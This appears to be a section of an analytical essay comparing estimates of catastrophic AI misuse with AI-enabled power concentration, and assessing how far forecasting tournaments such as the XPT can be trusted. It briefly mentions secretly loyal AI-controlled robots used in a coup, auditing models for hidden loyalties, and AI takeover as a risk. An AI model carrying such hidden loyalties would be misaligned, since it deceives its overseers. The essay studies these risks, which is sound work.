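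The two risks don't differ clearly by cause either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes dangers by features such as whether someone intends the harm, whether the AI does its job competently, and whether the danger comes from humans or from AI. In both a biological attack and an AI-enabled coup, the harm would be intended, the AI would be competent, and the danger would come from humans. Chin's definition of catastrophe also covers both, since it includes several million deaths and severe disruption of the global political order.

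Two questions are enough to sort most cases:

1. **Who directed the AI towards the harmful act?** If nobody did, because the system malfunctioned or pursued its own goals, the case belongs to neither risk.
2. **What was the outcome?** Death or destruction on a mass scale makes it catastrophic misuse. A small group holding largely unchecked power makes it extreme power concentration. If both happened, it belongs under both headings but counts once in any total.

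| Case | Who directed the AI | Outcome | Heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loner gets an AI system's help to make a virus | The loner | 2 million deaths, no change of government | Misuse |
| An executive seizes a government with secretly loyal military robots | The executive | Few deaths, no remaining checks on the executive | Power concentration |
| A state conquers its rivals with AI-designed weapons | The state's leaders | Millions of deaths, then permanent rule over the survivors | Both |

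The third case shows why a weapons programme should not have its own heading. If the state never used the weapons and gained no control over anyone, neither catastrophe would have happened. If it fought a war that killed millions and ended in a negotiated peace, the case would count only as misuse.

The test is less clear-cut when one disaster leads to another. Martin describes surveillance that governments introduce out of a real need to stop people from using dangerous AI, and that then grows into permanent control. An attack that prompted such surveillance would be misuse, and the regime that followed would be power concentration. Their harms are separate, but estimates of the damage from attacks and estimates of the danger of tyranny might both include the political aftermath.

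Published estimates do not share a rule for classifying state violence. The MIT study groups national weapons programmes with weapons and cyberattacks, while Amodei discusses attacks by governments in his section on seizing power. If the MIT study had used Amodei's division and just two percentage points had moved across, its figures would have changed from 21% for weapons and 18% for power centralization to 19% and 20%. The classification of state violence could therefore determine which risk is rated higher.

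### How much worse would power concentration have to be?

Power concentration has the larger expected harm when its harm, divided by the harm from misuse, exceeds the probability of misuse divided by the probability of power concentration. For the MIT study's estimates the break-even ratio is:

21% ÷ 18% = 1.17

If the average catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks were as bad as 10 million deaths, the average one from power centralization would have to be at least as bad as 11.7 million deaths, a ratio of 1.17. The ratio is 1.18 with yearly risks and falls to 1.09 with pragmatic mitigations, where the estimates are 12% and 11%.

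The ratio is less precise than its two decimal places imply. It is 0.61 using the low end of the study's confidence interval for weapons and the high end for power centralization, and 2.27 using the reverse. Both combinations are extreme, but they show that sampling error alone could put the break-even point on either side of 1.

Overlap between the two estimates also affects their ratio. Suppose that 10 percentage points of each estimate describe the same futures, in which leaders use AI weapons to take control. Those futures add the same harm to both risks, so the comparison depends on the remaining 11% and 8%, and the ratio rises to 1.38. If the overlap were 15 points, the ratio would be 2.

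If authoritarian lock-in is as bad as 100 million deaths, in line with the organisers' suggestion, and every other catastrophe in either category is as bad as a million, power centralization would have the larger expected harm even if only one in 600 of its catastrophes involved lock-in. But if the average weapons catastrophe killed 10 million people, because some were severe pandemics, about one in nine power-centralization catastrophes would have to involve lock-in. The comparison depends much more on these assumptions than on the three-point gap between the probabilities.

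Other pairs of estimates give very different ratios. The last column uses an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which is Righetti's central estimate for an epidemic started by a lone attacker.

| Misuse estimate, yearly | Power estimate, yearly | Break-even ratio | Harm needed, in equivalent deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic, no condition: 0.3% | Coup in the United States: 0.35% | 0.86 | 2.1 million |
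| Epidemic, if AI matches top virologists: 1.5% | Coup in the United States: 0.35% | 4.3 | 11 million |
| Epidemic, no condition: 0.3% | Stable totalitarianism: 0.003% | 100 | 250 million |

A high ratio is not necessarily hard to meet, because the events differ so much. Many people would consider a totalitarian regime lasting millennia far worse than 250 million deaths. They might find it harder to say whether a coup in one country, which could end after a decade, is as bad as 11 million deaths. So someone could think power concentration passes the test at a ratio of 100 but fails it at 4.3.

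These results are only illustrative because each has mismatches. The MIT categories are so broad that readers can't use the ratio of 1.17 to compare mass attacks with dictatorships unless they know what share of its category each makes up.

The epidemic estimate is the median of 46 specialists' answers, while the coup estimate is one researcher's guess. Comparing them also assumes that an average over 30 years applies to 2028. The epidemic estimate includes laboratory accidents and attacks without AI, so it overstates the risk of epidemics from AI misuse, but it omits cyberattacks and other weapons. The coup estimate covers only the United States. These errors bias the comparison in different directions, and nobody has measured any of them.

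Raising the epidemic estimate to 1.5% adds another mismatch, because only the epidemic estimate then assumes a particular AI ability. An AI system that matches top virologists might also help people planning a coup. If the same progress raised the yearly risk of a coup fivefold, the ratio would return to 0.86. For stable totalitarianism, the mismatch is mostly in severity, because a regime has to outlast every empire in history to count, whereas the threshold for an epidemic is 100,000 deaths.

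In the AXRP interview, Davidson ranked AI-enabled coups second in importance to AI takeover, ahead of AI-assisted bioterrorism and the misuse of AI in cyberattacks. Davidson had not thought about the comparison in depth, but found it easier to see how a coup could have permanent effects. If Davidson accepted 1.5% a year for an epidemic and ranked the risks by expected harm, Davidson would have to consider a US coup more than 4.3 times as bad as the average epidemic.

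However, Davidson may not accept a figure near 1.5%. Davidson also argued that very few people want to kill everyone, that companies test their models for this danger, and that powerful people have strong reasons to want defences against it, whereas many people want more power and some of them will already control AI. These are arguments about probability, and Davidson gave no number for a biological attack, so the ranking could rest on a much lower ratio.

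## How far should these estimates be trusted?

Nobody has found a reliable way to tell whose estimates of a rare catastrophe are accurate. In the largest attempt, a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe was between five and six times that of superforecasters, and both groups changed their estimates little over four months of debate. By 2025, 38 of the shorter-range questions had answers, and participants' accuracy on those was almost unrelated to how worried they were about the risks by 2100. Estimates of power concentration have been tested even less and come from far fewer people.

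### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants forecast alone, then joined teams in which they read each other's reasons, argued in writing and revised their numbers. Good written arguments could win prizes. Nobody can pay for accuracy about 2100 in advance, so for long-range questions the organisers had participants predict what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and rewarded those who came closest. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* (2023), give these medians:

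| Chance by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in that field |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 0.8% | 3% |
| An engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.01% | 1% |

None of these estimates is specific to AI misuse. The AI rows cover every way AI might kill people, and the pathogen rows include events that don't involve AI. No row would include a dictatorship established without killing anyone.

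The pathogen figures are also the least reliable. The institute's funders worried that a debate about engineered plagues would spread dangerous ideas, so participants answered the pathogen questions in a separate survey without discussing them. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, and the hundredfold gap on extinction depends on their answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reported that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this is puzzling if participants were sifting the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result is due that could embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk made extreme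 forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

In comments on the announcement, some participants described more mundane obstacles, including hastily written notes, feedback that took more than a week and teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter said that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore good evidence that written debate between busy strangers does not close the gap, but weaker evidence that the gap cannot be closed.

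For a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people because they disagreed about AI, and asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of risk, which might seem to favour the sceptics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the estimated probabilities of human extinction from any cause by 2100. Among superforecasters, the top fifth at predicting others' answers gave 0.4% and the bottom fifth gave 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%.

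The superforecasters' higher scores may be weak evidence about whose estimates are right. They outscored experts only at predicting the estimates of other superforecasters, a small group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which makes those with unusual views worse at predicting others' estimates. Since most participants gave low estimates, someone who gave 30% would tend to score poorly even if 30% were correct.

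### What the first 38 answers settled

The tournament had 172 questions, and 38 of them had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares the forecasts with what happened. On AI, both groups had expected much less progress than there was. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

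| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The experts did better here, but that may only be because they expect new technology of any kind to advance quickly. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50.

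Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat educated members of the public, but the typical forecaster did no better than simply predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to prefer a panel's median to any one member's number, at least for forecasts a few years ahead.

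The correlations between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-range views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to trust, but it gives readers almost no help in choosing between the superforecasters' 2% and the experts' 12%.

The superforecasters expected slower AI progress than has since occurred, but their own answers suggest that this only partly explains their low estimates of risk. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that cheap AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median was 1%, up from 0.225% in their earlier estimates of extinction from AI, and the experts' was 6%, up from 2%. The gap narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was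 about what very capable AI would do, as it was among the economists in the later study of AI's economic effects.

More recent forecasts of AI progress have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was nearly right on several tests of software, mathematics and computer use. The exception was Cybench, which tests hacking skill and is the most relevant of these tests to misuse. Forecasters underestimated the Cybench result by 20 percentage points.

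### The people who choose to answer

In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard University based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about superhuman AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that before the talk, the median answer among 89 audience members was a 40–60% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. AI researchers gave a median of 5% to almost the same question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues.

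People who attend a talk predicting that everyone will die are not a representative sample, but self-selection may not explain the whole difference. The Harvard survey asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, had them choose from ranges instead of writing in an answer, and took place more than two years later. Responses to a statement that several surveys used word for word, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, allow a cleaner comparison. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed with it, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

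The answers also changed easily. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median rose to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and eight kept theirs.

Most of the surveys that cover misuse have a milder form of the same problem. The XPT's organisers recruited some of their experts through organisations that work on existential risk. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of the effective altruism movement treat existential risks as a priority.

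Self-selection probably distorts a comparison of two risks less when both estimates come from the same survey. In the XPT, people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons. A panel of unusually worried people will therefore tend to raise both numbers, and if both doubled, their ratio would stay the same. But when the estimates come from separate sources, such as the biology experts' 0.3% and Davidson's 10%, the comparison also reflects any difference in how prone to worry the respondents are.

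Specialists' estimates of risks in their own field may also be skewed, because people's views of a risk affect whether they enter the field. Someone who thinks engineered plagues are a serious threat is more likely to make a career of preventing them, which would raise specialists' estimates. This selection can also lower estimates, since a person who thinks AI could kill everyone may decide against building it.

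The XPT's biorisk experts were much more worried than the superforecasters about engineered pathogens killing a tenth of humanity, but they do not seem to be alarmist in general. They put the chance of a natural pandemic killing that many people at 0.85%, slightly below the superforecasters' 1%. The median expert also expected no bioweapon attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050, while the superforecasters expected 0.038 by non-state groups such as terrorists and 0.15 by states, roughly a one-in-five chance in all. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. They may also have had other routes in mind, such as an AI system that releases a pathogen itself.

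For misuse, readers can at least compare specialists' estimates with those of generalists who have no stake in the subject. Nobody has asked a panel of superforecasters for the chance of an AI-enabled coup, so the estimates for power concentration come almost entirely from people who have chosen to write about it. These estimates may be too high, because someone who thinks the danger is one in 10,000 has little reason to publish a report about it.

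### Wording, and very small numbers

The form of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. In a public survey that accompanied the XPT, people who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. Bouchard (2025) notes this 750,000-fold difference in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

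An employee of the institute expected the effect to be smaller for experts, who mostly had a view already, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousand times smaller would still be enormous. Davidson's 40% steps and Clare's 25% and 5% all come from people thinking in round percentages, and there are few of those to choose from below 1%.

Bouchard's article also prompted the correction of LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress. The institute had presented the figure as a probability, but it was the share of panellists expected to choose that scenario in 2030. Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

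Two imaginary experts show how much this matters. The first gives rapid progress a 23% chance and trusts the panel to recognise it unanimously and never to see it when it isn't there. The second gives it only a 10% chance, but thinks 86% of the panel would choose it if it happened and 16% would choose it if it didn't. On average, the second expert expects a share of:

0.1 × 86% + 0.9 × 16% = 23%

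Both would give the same answer, although one thinks rapid progress is more than twice as likely as the other does. The institute did not accept the objection at first, but a blogger who writes as titotal then took it up and persuaded them. The institute had changed the wording by 2 December 2025.

The question asked forecasters to predict votes because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress has been "rapid", but the organisers can count votes and reward whoever predicted them best. The error does not affect LEAP's forecasts of what would happen if progress were rapid, but it means nobody should use the 23% to turn those forecasts into overall probabilities.

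Very small probabilities are hard to elicit and slow to test against experience. The institute's plans for future tournaments, in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), include finding better ways to elicit them. To see why testing is slow, suppose one forecaster gives a human-caused epidemic a 0.3% chance each year and another gives it 1.5%. The first forecast implies a 97% chance of ten years without such an epidemic, and the second implies an 86% chance. A decade without one would therefore favour the lower estimate by only 1.13 to 1.

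Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, make a more basic objection. Even a perfect estimate of the chance of passing a threshold may reveal little about expected harm. If *P*(*x*) is the chance that harm exceeds *x*, the expected harm from events above a threshold *K* is:

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from *K* upwards

The first term counts the harm as if every event only just reached the threshold. The second adds the harm beyond the threshold, which can be far larger.

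If an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people has a 0.3% chance of happening each year, the expected death toll depends on how quickly larger tolls become less likely. If each doubling of the toll cut the probability of reaching it to a quarter, the average epidemic of this kind would kill 200,000 people, for an expected 600 deaths a year. If each doubling cut that probability only to 71% of its previous value, up to a limit of 8 billion deaths, the average would be about 28 million and the expected toll about 85,000 a year. Taleb and colleagues think that pandemics and wars behave more like the second case.

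The claim that forecasting tournaments have no benefit for such risks goes too far. Organisers can ask about several thresholds, as LEAP and the MIT study did, and recover part of the curve that a single probability leaves out. But the objection is serious for anyone who multiplies a single probability by a typical death toll.

### What each risk has to go on

Forecasters often start from how often something has happened before. The XPT's teams disagreed about which past bioweapons attacks to count. Most teams counted only attacks that would have met the question's definition, which gave a starting rate of zero for most questions. The main exception was state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, because Japan had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War.

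Forecasters still had to rely on judgment even with a longer historical record. The teams mostly thought that natural diseases had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years about once every 300 years, which would imply a 20–24% chance of another such outbreak by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 3.63%. Many forecasters argued that modern medicine had made such outbreaks less likely. They may be right, but that argument lowered the estimate to about a sixth of what the record implied.

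titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, argues that past data are generally unreliable for the extreme cases that matter most. Deaths from AI so far are too few to form a trend, and they come from today's systems instead of the ones people fear.

For misuse, researchers can partly make up for this with experiments, which have already led specialists to revise their forecasts of biological misuse. These experiments provide little evidence about how many people would want to attack, but they can reveal a wrong estimate of attackers' ability before anyone gets hurt.

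Estimates of power concentration can draw on plenty of history, since coups and democratic backsliding are far more common than plagues made in laboratories. But if AI removes the need for accomplices, that history is more useful for estimating how often people try to seize power than how often they would succeed. Researchers could test whether auditors can find a secret loyalty in a model, which bears on one of the two uncertain steps in Davidson's estimate. However, Davidson has not said how the 10% estimate should change if the auditors failed, whereas the biology experts tied their forecasts to particular test results.

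The number of independent opinions also differs. If the errors of any two people in a group of *n* have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of this many independent people:

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

The few people who work on AI-enabled coups collaborate closely, so their errors are probably more strongly correlated than those of biosecurity specialists, who also share assumptions. The more correlated the errors are, the less information each additional estimate adds. To use hypothetical correlations, if five people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, their estimates are about as informative as 1.7 independent ones. Forty-six people's estimates are about as informative as 8.4 independent ones if the correlation is 0.1, but only about two if it is 0.5.

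This makes the power estimates less reliable, but not necessarily too high. They probably come from people who are more worried than average, which pushes the numbers up. But Davidson's figure covers only one country, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. If the power estimates assume the same slow progress, they could be too low, though so could the misuse estimates.

### Are rough numbers better than none?

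In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against basing policy on such estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that evidence of an existential danger may arrive too late to be useful, but argue that governments have to set priorities and do not prepare for every imaginable catastrophe, such as an alien invasion. In their view, putting a percentage on speculation makes it seem more authoritative than it is. The MIT study similarly describes its percentages, in a footnote, as summaries of what experts believe and not as calibrated frequencies.

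Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replied that probabilities for rare and unprecedented events can still help policymakers, because they let people track who is usually right about AI and can be used alongside scenarios and verbal predictions. Hickman works for the forecasting platform Metaculus and so has an interest in the answer. The argument about tracking who is right is also weaker for events in 2100, given what the XPT found about short-range accuracy.

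A better argument for giving numbers is that vague words hide disagreement. When 80,000 Hours calls the chance of extreme power concentration high enough to be very concerning, readers who think it is 0.5% and readers who think it is 20% can both agree. Davidson's 10% for a coup is a guess too, but readers can dispute the steps behind it. Refusing to give a number also involves a guess. A government that ignores a danger acts as if the probability were low, and it has no better evidence for that.

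People can also agree on what to do even when their probability estimates are far apart. XPT participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among existential risks. Superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their median estimates of the probability of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

How much error is tolerable depends on the decision. Suppose a measure costing $100 million a year would halve a 0.3% yearly risk of an epidemic that kills 2.5 million people. It would save an expected 3,750 lives a year, worth $37.5 billion at $10 million each. If the true risk were a hundred times lower, the benefit would still be $375 million, so even a very poor estimate is good enough to justify the measure. Using the MIT study's 21% and 18% to choose between misuse and power concentration requires much more accuracy, because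 a small error in either number could reverse the choice.
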